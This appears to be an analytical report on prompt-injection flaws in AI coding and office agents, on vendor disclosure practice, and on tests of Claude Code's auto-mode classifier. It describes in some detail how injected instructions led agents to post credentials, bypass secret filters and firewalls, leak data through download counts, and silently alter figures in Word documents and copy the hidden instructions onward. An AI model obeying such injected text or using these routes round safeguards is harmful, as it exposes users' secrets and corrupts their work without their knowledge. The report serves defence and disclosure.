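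Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests, the changes that contributors propose to a project's code. Guan explains in his post, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026), that the tool copied a pull request's title straight into the prompt and did not limit which commands Claude could run. An attacker could write a title that made Claude collect the job's credentials and post them in its review as a "security finding". The credentials also appeared in the job's log, which maintainers rarely read.

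Gemini CLI Action works on a project's issues. The researchers added a fake "trusted content" section to an issue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Gemini treated the section as authoritative and published its own key in a public comment. Ye and colleagues' experiments with role tags would predict this kind of mistake.

Copilot Agent was better protected. GitHub had added a filter to keep secrets away from the agent's commands, a scanner to catch secrets in outgoing code, and a firewall. Guan got past all three because the filter did not cover every program on the machine, the scanner recognised secrets only in their usual form, and the firewall had to allow connections to GitHub, where the agent publishes its work. This attack also needed a maintainer to assign the issue to Copilot. But the instructions were in a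 comment that GitHub does not display, so the maintainer would have seen only a harmless request.

By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs triggered by pull requests from an outsider's copy of a project, which limits the attack on Anthropic's tool. Guan says some projects override this default but doesn't estimate how many. The default doesn't cover issues, so it would not have stopped the attack on Gemini.

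### How the vendors answered

The table combines Guan's account with The Next Web's and with the dates given by Black & White Path, in *Prompt Injection Threat*.

| | Anthropic, Claude Code Security Review | Google, Gemini CLI Action | GitHub, Copilot Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 17 October 2025 | 29 October 2025 | 8 February 2026 |
| Severity | Critical, 9.4 out of 10 (at first 9.3) | No published score | At first "Informative", with no significant risk |
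| First answer | Asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens | Accepted the report | Called it a known issue that it could not reproduce |
| Fix | Blocked one command | Added warnings to the model's instructions | Unclear; said it was exploring restrictions |
| Bounty | $100, 25 November 2025 | $1,337, 20 January 2026 | $500, 4 March 2026 |
| Public notice by 15 April | New security notes in the documentation; no advisory or CVE | No advisory or CVE | No advisory or CVE |

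GitHub reopened the report after Guan sent it the code of Copilot's filter, which he had recovered from the published program. The code showed that GitHub had designed Copilot to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub paid him but still described the flaw as a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to further restrict access to the secrets. Black & White Path reports that GitHub deployed a fix in March, which is hard to reconcile with GitHub's reply.

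A known limitation can still be dangerous, and GitHub's awareness of it did not help a maintainer who was about to assign an issue to Copilot. But the reply explains why GitHub might not have considered the report a new vulnerability. If the company had already decided to accept the weakness for a time, Guan had mainly shown it how serious the consequences could be.

Anthropic gave a different reason, telling Guan that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", which in effect put the attack outside the tool's threat model. A vendor can reasonably sell a tool that is only safe on trusted contributors' code, provided users know this. But maintainers have most reason to want a security review when they don't know the contributor. Anthropic also rated the flaw critical, so it evidently thought some users were in danger. Users who had installed the tool before Anthropic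 updated its documentation had little reason to go back and read it.

Anthropic's and Google's fixes were narrow. Guan argues that an attacker could get the same result with commands other than the one Anthropic blocked, although he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. He wanted Anthropic to permit only the few commands a security review needs. Google's warnings depended on the model following them, and its agent kept the same tools.

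Guan's timing was conventional. He published 180 days after reporting to Anthropic, 168 days after reporting to Google and 66 days after reporting to GitHub, and all three had already paid him. He also published a working demonstration of the attack on Anthropic's tool. This would have been a modest risk if users had already received an advisory telling them to update, but they had not, so users of old versions learned about the flaw at the same time as attackers.

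### When a flaw should receive a CVE

The CVE Program, which oversees the identifiers, defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include the flaws behind most of these attacks. Its definition covers a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to expose data, alter it or make a system unavailable. The program's rules bar the organisations that assign CVEs from refusing one solely because a product uses AI or runs in the cloud. However, large vendors usually assign CVEs for their own products, so the company whose product has the flaw often decides first whether it qualifies.

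GitHub has the best case for a silent fix. Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's machines, so every customer gets a change as soon as GitHub makes it, and a vulnerability scanner on a customer's computer would have no old version to find.

Even then, a silent fix only prevents future attacks. Customers whose tokens may already have been stolen need to know to replace them, and Guan advises them to check old Copilot issues for hidden comments. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has issued CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services since 2024, even when customers have nothing to install. In 2025 it issued one for EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it had fixed on its own servers. Microsoft had therefore already shown that a hosted agent can have a CVE, though GitHub may have thought its own flaw less serious.

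The argument for silence is much weaker for the other two tools, which projects add to their own automated jobs. A project can let such a tool update itself or pin it to one version until somebody changes the setting. Security teams often recommend pinning because it protects a project if an attacker publishes a malicious update, as happened with Cline. But a pinned project also keeps any flaw in that version, so the vendor's silence harms some of the more careful users. They have no particular reason to update if the vendor announces nothing, and their scanners won't flag the old version without a CVE.

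A serious argument against issuing CVEs for prompt injection is that users might read "fixed" and go back to running the agent on anyone's pull requests, even though Anthropic had only blocked one command. The Next Web attributes the vendors' silence to the lack of an established framework for disclosing such flaws, but doesn't accept this as an excuse, because a stolen token is just as useful to an attacker however they got it.

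Anthropic had been issuing CVEs for flaws of this sort. It issued one in August 2025 for the network commands that Rehberger found in Claude Code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026) describes another, from 3 February 2026, for a flaw that let Claude Code write files outside the user's project without permission. To exploit it, an attacker had to get the model to read untrusted text. Anthropic corrected the code that should have limited the damage, but the fix did not address the model's weakness.

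Anthropic could have treated Claude Code Security Review the same way. It had chosen in its own code to give the tool unlimited access to commands, and it changed that code in a later version. In an advisory, it could have listed the earlier versions, explained that the change blocked only one route, and warned users not to run the tool on strangers' pull requests. Google's first repair is harder to describe as a fixed version, because it consisted of new instructions to the model, which do not enforce anything. But Google could still have told users to remove tools that the agent didn't need.

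Vendors should probably assign a CVE whenever they change installed software to limit what a misled agent can do, because users then need to know which versions lack the change. An advisory is useful even when a flaw has no fix, as long as users can protect themselves by changing a setting, replacing a credential or switching the agent off.

### Meged's repeated reports

In late July 2026 Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security firm Novee, disclosed flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which he then demonstrated at the Black Hat security conference in August. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged attacked the vendors' own GitHub projects in their default configurations. Anyone who had copied those configurations could have had the same problem.

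Meged blames the harness, the software around a model that runs its commands and determines which ones need approval. He told Help Net Security, in *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, that prompt injection is "just the delivery mechanism". The harness might approve a command because the command only reads a file, then publish the output because publishing is the default. Each step could be sensible on its own, but together they can put a secret on a public page.

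He found a related problem in OpenAI's Codex. Its sandbox protected a list of locations, but some workflows pass files from one stage to the next. An attacker who controlled an early stage could put something in those files that a later stage would trust.

Meged reported several flaws in Claude Code Action, an Anthropic tool that runs Claude Code in GitHub jobs. Each time, Anthropic patched the flaw and paid him. He learned from each patch which actions Anthropic now treated as safe or unsafe, so he knew where to look next. By the last round, he could recover secrets without the agent connecting to an attacker's server, writing a file or leaving a trace in the logs. Microsoft's threat researchers separately found that the same tool could expose a job's secrets when it processed untrusted text.

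The last method appears to be the one behind CVE-2026-54316, which Anthropic credits to Novee. Claude Code could open any page on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, without asking the user. According to MITRE's record of the flaw, Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads, and an attacker could read data from those counts. The agent would encode a secret in which files it requested, much as Ayush Paul had used a choice of links to get data out of the Claude chatbot. Hugging Face was a reasonable site to trust, but strangers could create files there and see their download counts.

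### What paying for each bypass can hide

Meged complains that bounties pay for one bug at a time. A vendor can pay for every report and still treat each as an isolated mistake. He argues that when the same researcher keeps defeating the same part of the design, the payments create a "perverse signal" that the matter is closed, although the underlying exposure remains.

He was careful not to accuse Anthropic of bad faith. He said that the company had treated him well and was right to pay, that its system ran dozens of checks, and that its fixes "weren't inadequate or lazy". Each patch closed the hole he had reported, but the attacks that still worked became harder to detect with each round, which is worrying for users who rely on logs to notice a theft.

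Meged is right about the signal, but the payments may be the least important part of it. They gave him a reason to return, and Anthropic would probably have learned of fewer flaws without them. The misleading part is that Anthropic closes each report without telling users that the reports have a common cause. It could keep paying for each bypass and also publicly explain the weakness behind them.

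Guan's experience suggests that bounties can also be too small. A $100 payment for a flaw that Anthropic itself scored at 9.4 gives a researcher little reason to spend more days testing whether the fix works.

Meged proposes that the harness check again whether something is safe when it is used. Reading a configuration file may be harmless while the contents stay inside the job, but the harness should run another check before posting them in public. It can do this in ordinary code, without determining whether the model has been misled. Developers would have to trace everything an agent produces through each later stage, which is more work than blocking a command. They would also lose some convenience, since an agent that reviews code has to publish something.

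### Google's maximum-severity advisory

Meged contrasted the isolated payments with Google's handling of his report on Gemini CLI, the program that Gemini CLI Action runs. Google called its change an "Update to the Trust Model", a name he thought identified the problem as one of design. Google's advisory of 24 April 2026, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), rates the flaws 10.0, the maximum severity.

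The advisory covers two flaws in Gemini CLI. In automated jobs, the tool trusted the project's folder and loaded settings from it, even if a stranger had supplied the files, so malicious settings could run commands on the machine. In the mode that approved actions automatically, it also ignored detailed limits on the agent's commands. If a maintainer had permitted only one harmless command, the agent could still run any other. An attacker could exploit this second flaw through prompt injection.

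Google fixed both in version 0.39.1. Automated jobs now have to state that a folder is trusted before Gemini CLI loads the folder's settings, and the program enforces the limits on commands in automatic mode. Google warned that these changes could break existing jobs, some of them silently. It told users who had pinned a version to upgrade and review their settings.

That disruption may help explain why Google published such a thorough notice. A company can hardly break customers' automated jobs without telling them, but it can quietly make a small fix, such as adding a line to a model's instructions, even when users would benefit from knowing about it.

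Google reserved CVE-2026-12537 on 17 June and published it on 24 June, two months after the advisory, according to MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026). The record describes the malicious settings file but not the ignored limits on commands. Upgrading fixes both, but someone who reads only the CVE could wrongly conclude that a project is safe because it never loads files from strangers.

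The severity scores are also uncertain, since each flaw has two different ones. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), a page from Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives Google's flaw 10.0 on the newest version of the standard scale and 7.8 on an older one. Intruder lists the Claude Code flaw at both 6.0 (medium) and 9.1 (critical). The higher score is based on the assumptions that the attack needs no user involvement and that it could seriously damage data as well as expose it. The second assumption looks wrong for a flaw that only leaks data. A company that patches only critical flaws could reach opposite decisions depending on which score its scanner shows.

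### Whether practice changed after April

Google's practice seems to have improved. It had published nothing about Guan's Gemini report, but nine days after his post it issued a detailed advisory on related flaws, and it later added the CVE. Guan's publicity may have contributed little to this, since Google thanked Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security for the reports behind the advisory and had probably been preparing such a large change for some time.

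Anthropic also published an advisory for Meged's last flaw, which it fixed in version 2.1.163. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) dates the advisory to 17 June, and the official CVE record followed on 23 June. Anthropic said in the advisory, quoted in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50594*, that users with automatic updates already had the fix, and it advised everyone else to update.

The notice reached at least one company that would otherwise have had trouble knowing it was affected. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* reports that OpenShift Dev Spaces, a Red Hat product for programmers, included Claude Code 2.1.138. Red Hat listed the fix as deferred, so the CVE did not make the product safe, but customers could see that they had a vulnerable version and decide whether to keep using it.

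This was not a new policy for Anthropic, which had issued a similar CVE in February. It had also continued to fix some flaws without announcing them. In May, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reported Guan's complaint about a flaw in the sandbox that limits which network addresses Claude Code can reach. An attacker could disguise a forbidden address as a permitted one. Guan said the flaw had been present since October 2025, and that Anthropic had neither assigned it a CVE nor mentioned it in the release notes.

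Anthropic replied that its own staff had found the flaw first. It had put the fix in public code on 27 March and released it in Claude Code on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. That is a good reason not to pay Guan, but it does not explain why Anthropic didn't tell users about the flaw. Someone who had relied on the sandbox over the winter would want to know that it could fail, whoever found the flaw.

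Guan also objected to how Anthropic had announced an earlier sandbox flaw that another researcher had found. A setting meant to block all network traffic had allowed all of it. Anthropic assigned the flaw a CVE, but listed it under an underlying software library rather than Claude Code. Many Claude Code users would never have heard of the library, so they would probably have missed the notice.

eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released mitigations for the flaws Meged found. The three flaws in Guan's April post do not appear to have received CVEs since. Anthropic has appointed Lindsey Cerkovnik as its head of vulnerability disclosure, and she could make its practice more consistent by publishing a rule for when the company will issue an advisory.

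## Publishing an attack on Copilot for Word that had no full fix

Microsoft treated Håkon Måløy much better than Cline had treated Khan. In March 2026 Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, told Microsoft that hidden instructions in a document could make Copilot for Word alter a report and copy the same instructions into it. Microsoft acknowledged his message within three days, confirmed the behaviour, worked with him for months and shipped two changes. The attack still worked when he published it on 28 July, 144 days after he first told Microsoft.

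The embargo failed with Cline because nobody read the report. Microsoft cooperated on the Copilot for Word attack but still had no complete fix, so the purpose of delaying publication is less obvious.

### How the instructions spread

*Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) gives the example of an employee who drafts a financial report with Copilot, using a market analysis from a trusted website as a source. An attacker has broken into the site and hidden a paragraph of instructions in the analysis, in small white type. Word removes colour and font size before it sends the text to the language model, so Copilot reads the hidden paragraph like any other. In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot followed the hidden instructions to halve every financial figure in the draft, then copy the paragraph into the new document and hide it there. It did not tell the user about either change.

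The attack continues when a colleague uses the finished report as a source. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026), Måløy tested this by attaching only the infected first-quarter report. Copilot halved the figures in the second-quarter draft and added the hidden paragraph again. Anyone who investigated the wrong figures would find an internal report and no trace of the original analysis.

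The user doesn't have to attach the infected file, because Copilot can search their online storage for relevant sources. In one test, it picked up the malicious analysis from outside the folder that held the others. But each new copy of the instructions requires someone to draft or edit a document with Copilot while an infected file is among the sources. Måløy reported no real attacks.

He calls the result an AI worm, after the programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Earlier AI worms include Morris II, a 2024 research demonstration that spread through email assistants, and Rehberger's AgentHopper, which spread through programmers' code. Måløy claims only that his is among the first to spread through documents in a mainstream office suite.

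The attack is hard to contain because it doesn't need to send any data out. Microsoft (2025) lists blocking known exfiltration methods among its defences against indirect prompt injection. Rehberger found a chain of flaws that let him steal data from Copilot, and Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* reports that Microsoft assigned a CVE and patched the flaws. In Måløy's attack, by contrast, the harmful action is writing text in a document, which users want Copilot for Word to do.

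### Two measures in 144 days

Måløy sent Microsoft videos, steps to reproduce the attack and his exact prompts on 6 March, and said he would wait 90 days. Microsoft's first measure, a new version of Copilot's editing feature, went live on 3 April. On 9 April Måløy confirmed that his original wording no longer worked, but he succeeded with a different prompt the same day, and Microsoft opened a second case.

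The 90 days ran out in early June, but Måløy moved publication to 15 July at Microsoft's request. On 14 July, Microsoft took its second measure, upgrading the underlying model to GPT-5.5. By the next day, Måløy had repeated the whole attack on the newer GPT-5.6 with modified instructions. He then offered Microsoft two more weeks, according to Telepolis' *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie*.

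Willison (2026) was not surprised that there was still no defence against the full class of attack after 144 days. Måløy's explanation is that a model has to read an attacker's text to judge whether it is safe, and by then the text may already be influencing the judgement. A second model that checks the first has the same weakness.

This is a good argument against relying on detection, but it doesn't rule out every fix. Ordinary code could probably remove invisible text before Copilot reads a document, or stop Copilot from writing white text on a white page. The underlying weakness would remain, because an attacker could still put visible instructions on page 60 of an appendix, but a person checking the document might see them. Måløy has suggested that Copilot record which sources it used and what it changed, which would help a company trace an infection but wouldn't prevent one.

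Telepolis reported after the disclosure that another fix was in preparation, but neither Microsoft nor Måløy appears to have announced a complete fix since. In August Microsoft patched a different Copilot flaw, found by the security firm Varonis, that let a specially made link steal a user's data, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). That patch gives little reason for optimism about Word, because the Word attack can work without stealing data.

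### What Microsoft told its customers

The Hacker News searched three public databases and found no CVE or separate Microsoft advisory for the Word flaw. Måløy had earlier shown that hidden instructions in outside email could make Copilot in Outlook change meeting times in a daily summary, or put internal material into a reply to the attacker. Microsoft did publish an advisory for that flaw, *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability*, which says that customers have to act to resolve it. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that they need to turn on a setting that marks external senders.

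Halving the figures in a report is also tampering, so the type of harm doesn't explain why only the Outlook flaw received a CVE. Microsoft may have decided against one for the Word flaw because it had no setting to recommend. But The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* reports that Microsoft told customers to be careful with unknown content and to review what Copilot produces. It could have put the same advice in an advisory, where administrators would look for it.

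The advice is hard to follow because a halved figure may look as plausible as the correct one. Måløy recommends much the same precautions, and The Next Web comments that checking everything the assistant touches is close to doing the work yourself. A company could more realistically stop using Copilot for financial reports that draw on outside documents. But it would have to know about the attack first, and Microsoft says it has sold more than 30 million Copilot seats.

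### What the embargo achieved

An embargo works well when the vendor can fully fix the flaw. Aim Security kept EchoLeak, its 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, private until Microsoft had dealt with it. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that the flaw had affected no customers and required no action from them, so the delay did not harm them.

Måløy's embargo gave Microsoft two chances to stop the attack before criminals could read about it. The deadline may have helped, since the second measure went live one day before the planned publication. Microsoft might have upgraded the model then anyway. But Microsoft's customers used Copilot for those 144 days without a warning, and for the last 110 of them, Måløy and Microsoft both knew that blocking one wording had not stopped the attack.

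Waiting was reasonable while Microsoft was preparing a specific change that might have worked. The case for waiting weakened with each failed measure, especially because the second again relied on the model to resist the attack. Without a fixed limit on the wait, a vendor can always say that the next model will do better.

The embargo also covered more than it had to. When Måløy published, he described how the attack works but withheld the full prompt. He argued that organisations can't reduce a risk they don't know about, and that hiding the problem would provide "no additional protection". In April, he or Microsoft could have warned customers that Copilot might carry hidden instructions from one document into another, without releasing the prompt.

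An early warning would have carried some risk. Someone who knows that the attack is possible can try to write a prompt for it, so secrecy probably offered slightly more protection than Måløy acknowledges. But Morris II and AgentHopper were already public, and a skilled attacker didn't need Måløy to suggest combining a hidden instruction with a command to copy it.

### Bargury's argument against private reports

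Michael Bargury, who later traced the attack on Cline, had objected to such embargoes more than a year earlier. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, from April 2025, he starts by noting that security teams at rival companies share what they know about attacks. AI vendors ask researchers to report successful injections privately, which implies that sharing them publicly is irresponsible.

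Bargury thinks this request makes sense only if the vendor can fix the flaw. When a vendor blocks one prompt, another usually appears, often on the same day. Måløy's experience on 9 April fits this pattern.

Calling the flaw "fixed" while the weakness remains also does harm, because defenders relax. Bargury attributes the weakness to a design choice. An attacker who takes control of an agent can make it do anything it can do for its user, so every agent trades some safety for power. He says customers deserve to know how much risk the vendor has chosen for them. They won't understand it without vivid examples, and vendors won't hold back powerful features without public scrutiny.

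Bargury therefore wants researchers to treat injections as they treat malware. Nobody privately reports each new virus to Microsoft or Apple as an operating system vulnerability. Researchers share new viruses publicly as soon as they can, and nobody considers malware fixed because one file is on a blocklist.

He sees a use for private reports, because vendors sometimes take a risk without realising it. Those reports should describe the agent's architecture rather than a particular prompt. In the Word case, a researcher might report that Copilot reads text the user can't see, chooses its own sources and can write hidden text into a document. Microsoft could change each of these behaviours without predicting an attacker's wording.

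But a researcher may need a working prompt to get a vendor's attention, as the University of Washington researchers found when OpenAI declined their report on Atlas's design.

### Where the malware comparison fails

The comparison works best for injections that attackers are already using. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described websites with links that opened an AI assistant and gave it a prompt. This was meant to plant an instruction in the assistant's memory so that it might recommend a particular company weeks later. Microsoft's post showed other vendors and users what to look for without telling the people behind the links anything new.

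Malware researchers mostly share samples that criminals have already released, whereas Måløy invented his prompt, and attackers may not have had anything like it. A researcher who wrote and published a new, working virus would face much more criticism than one who shared an existing sample. The danger is that attackers will copy what is published, as Cline's intruder seems to have done with Khan's public tests.

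Bargury also writes that researchers share malware "or rather its hash". A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Security software can use it to recognise the file, but nobody can rebuild the malware from it. A prompt injection's hash would be almost useless, because changing one letter of the text changes the hash, and the altered attack may work just as well. To share something useful, a researcher would have to share the text itself, which anyone can copy.

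Malware authors change their files too, so security software also looks for suspicious patterns and behaviour. But antivirus companies can send new rules to millions of computers within hours. If Måløy had published his prompt, most companies that use Copilot could not have added a rule to Copilot to block it. They would have had to wait for Microsoft, which already had the prompt, and attackers could have used it the same day.

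Over a longer period, vendors can still train models on shared examples, and customers can use them to test a product before buying it. The examples are more likely to help filters catch a new attack if it closely resembles the old ones.

### Sixty-seven vendors and sixteen withheld identifiers

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025), since revised with newer models, tested attacks on email agents. Attacks built from published templates succeeded only 5% to 8% of the time. The researchers then designed emails that imitated technical notices, such as a warning about a full mailbox, and presented the attacker's goal as a necessary repair. These succeeded in 353 of 480 trials (74%). Six defences that reworded the prompt, marked outside text or used a language model to spot attacks still let through 70% to 73% of these emails.

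The result partly supports Bargury, because blocking known attacks did little to stop a new one. It also suggests that publishing every successful injection would not give defenders the kind of protection they get from malware samples.

Checking the agent's actions worked much better. The researchers wrote a guard that checks with the mail provider whether the mailbox is really full before the agent acts on such a claim, and then whether the user's task permits the action and the recipient. It blocked all 480 attacks. They built it for this attack, so other injections might get past it, but it shows that vendors can repair part of the design without relying on the model to recognise every trick.

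Wu and colleagues also tested 63 real email applications, using their own accounts and invented messages. They took control of all 63, usually within two attempts. They then reported the problem to the makers of these applications and of four frameworks that developers use to build agents. All four framework makers acknowledged it, but only 18 of the application makers did. The reports led to 16 CVEs.

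The flaws were still unfixed when the researchers published, so they withheld the CVE numbers, the vendors' names and the full attack texts to avoid giving attackers a list of vulnerable products. But withholding these details also made the CVEs useless to customers and spared the 45 application makers that had not acknowledged the problem any public pressure.

Withholding the applications' names does less harm because every application failed. Anyone who uses an email agent can reasonably assume it is vulnerable and remove its permission to send or delete mail. If half the applications had resisted the attack, users would have had a much stronger claim to know which ones.

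### What users, vendors and attackers get

| Approach | Users | Vendors | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy until a complete fix | Protection if a fix comes; otherwise no warning | Time without public pressure | No help, but they may find the flaw themselves |
| Måløy: name the product, withhold the prompt | A reason to change how they use Copilot | Early notice, then public pressure | An idea they still have to develop |
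| Bargury: publish working injections | Examples for judging and testing a product | Private notice of design mistakes only | Text they can copy at once |
| Wu and colleagues: publish results and a defence, withhold names | A general warning, but no way to look up their own product | A defence to adopt and little pressure to do so | A method, but no list of targets |

Måløy's approach is probably the best of these for a flaw without a full fix. Users mainly need to know which product is affected and what to stop doing with it, while attackers gain most from the exact wording of the attack. He could have published sooner. Rehberger had already shown with ChatGPT that a researcher can warn users while withholding the attack text. Bargury is right that vendors shouldn't call blocking one prompt a fix, but they can stop doing so without anyone publishing the next prompt.

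Withholding the prompt makes a claim harder for outsiders to check. That mattered little for Måløy, because Microsoft had confirmed the behaviour in March. If a vendor denies there is a problem, a researcher who keeps the prompt private has much less evidence to show the public.

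## Anthropic's test results for Claude Code's auto mode

Måløy argued that a second model can't reliably protect the first, because the attacker's text may influence both. Anthropic nevertheless uses a second model in Claude Code's auto mode, where it approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature on 24 March as a preview for Team customers. By 10 July all users could turn it on, and on 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most plans. A week earlier, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presented test results to justify the change and claimed that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested.

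### How auto mode decides

In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs most commands or changes a file. In auto mode, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude can read files freely and edit files inside the project, where programmers can check the changes later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block them. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking, then reconsiders anything it flagged by reasoning step by step.

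The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the files and web pages the agent has read. This partly answers Måløy's objection. If a web page contains an instruction to upload a file of passwords, the classifier receives the proposed upload, which the user did not request, but not the page. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations either, so a misled agent can't use them to get an action approved. An attacker can still influence the classifier indirectly, by getting Claude to propose an action that looks like part of the user's task.

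A separate scanner checks what the agent reads and adds a warning to anything that resembles an injection. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic tuned auto mode's classifier mainly to stop Claude from exceeding its instructions, for example by deleting shared files when asked to tidy up. In the company's first tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

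Auto mode did much worse in an early independent test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous requests that might lead it to do more than the user had authorised. Across 128 scenarios, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* More than a third of all actions were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. The researchers chose unusually hard cases and tested the preview version, so 81% is a poor estimate for everyday use in August, but it does show how much the miss rate depends on which cases a tester picks.

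### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's case for auto mode depends heavily on how poorly people review Claude Code's actions themselves. Someone who has to approve many actions may stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests altogether.

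The 97% figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Other researchers have found more direct signs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them. Some users had turned it on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the requests didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a user might approve a routine-looking command without knowing what was in the script it ran.

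Asking a person to review more actions can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found this in a simulation of a reviewer who gets tired, and Anthropic's experiment with real people suggests the same.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran.

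The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so combining the two would have stopped 943.

Fatigue explains only part of this. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but even fresh testers approved roughly five dangerous commands out of six. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may not have cared because none of their own files were at stake. A programmer asked to approve a command that would delete the company's database has a much stronger reason to refuse, so the study probably understates how well users protect their own work. But the gap between auto mode and the testers is so wide that auto mode would very likely still do better than a typical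 user on commands like these.

The comparison is less informative about careful users and about attacks. Anthropic used an average person clicking through requests as its standard, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The planted commands were obviously dangerous, while an attacker would try to make a command look ordinary.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment only weakly. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and the percentages don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions because they cover only flagged ones.

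### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios, which it had kept from Anthropic, ten times each. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of private data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5 in auto mode. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in the equivalent mode of OpenAI's Codex.

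Anthropic paid for this test and published the results, which favoured its own product. Keeping the scenarios secret was a safeguard, because Anthropic could not train its models or classifier on them. Anthropic also disclosed that the test left out safeguards built into each company's browser extension, and that OpenAI had since released a new version of its reviewer.

The test shows little about auto mode because the classifier had almost nothing to block. With no permission checks, only 0.09% of the attacks on the Claude models succeeded, or about two in 2,160 attempts. The Codex results are better evidence that a second model can help, because OpenAI's reviewer cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

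There could still be a real risk even though all 720 attempts failed. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all 720 fail is (1 − *p*)^720, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.42%. At any higher rate, the test would have had a better than 95% chance of recording at least one success, so 0.42% is the 95% upper bound on the true success rate.

But the ten runs of each scenario are not really independent, because if Claude recognises a trick once, it will probably recognise it the other nine times. If all ten runs always had the same outcome, the test would amount to only 72 independent results, and the upper bound would be about 4.1%. The appropriate figure is somewhere between that and the bound that assumes every run is independent.

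Small success rates matter because attackers can try many times. The table shows the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the success rate of a single attempt.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.42% (upper bound if all 720 are independent) | 4% | 34% | 98% |
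| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 4.1% (upper bound if only the 72 scenarios are) | 34% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The true rate for these attacks could be far below either bound. The bounds are only the highest rates that a test of this size can't rule out.

Repeated attempts on one target usually gain an attacker less than the formula predicts. The security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts in 33.6% and a hundred in 63%, according to The Decoder. If the attempts had been independent, ten would have succeeded in about 38% of cases and a hundred in about 99%. Some tasks are evidently much harder to attack than others.

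Newer models do far better on such tests. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes attack success rates against Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company. Anthropic's best model still fails sometimes when someone outside the company picks the attacks.

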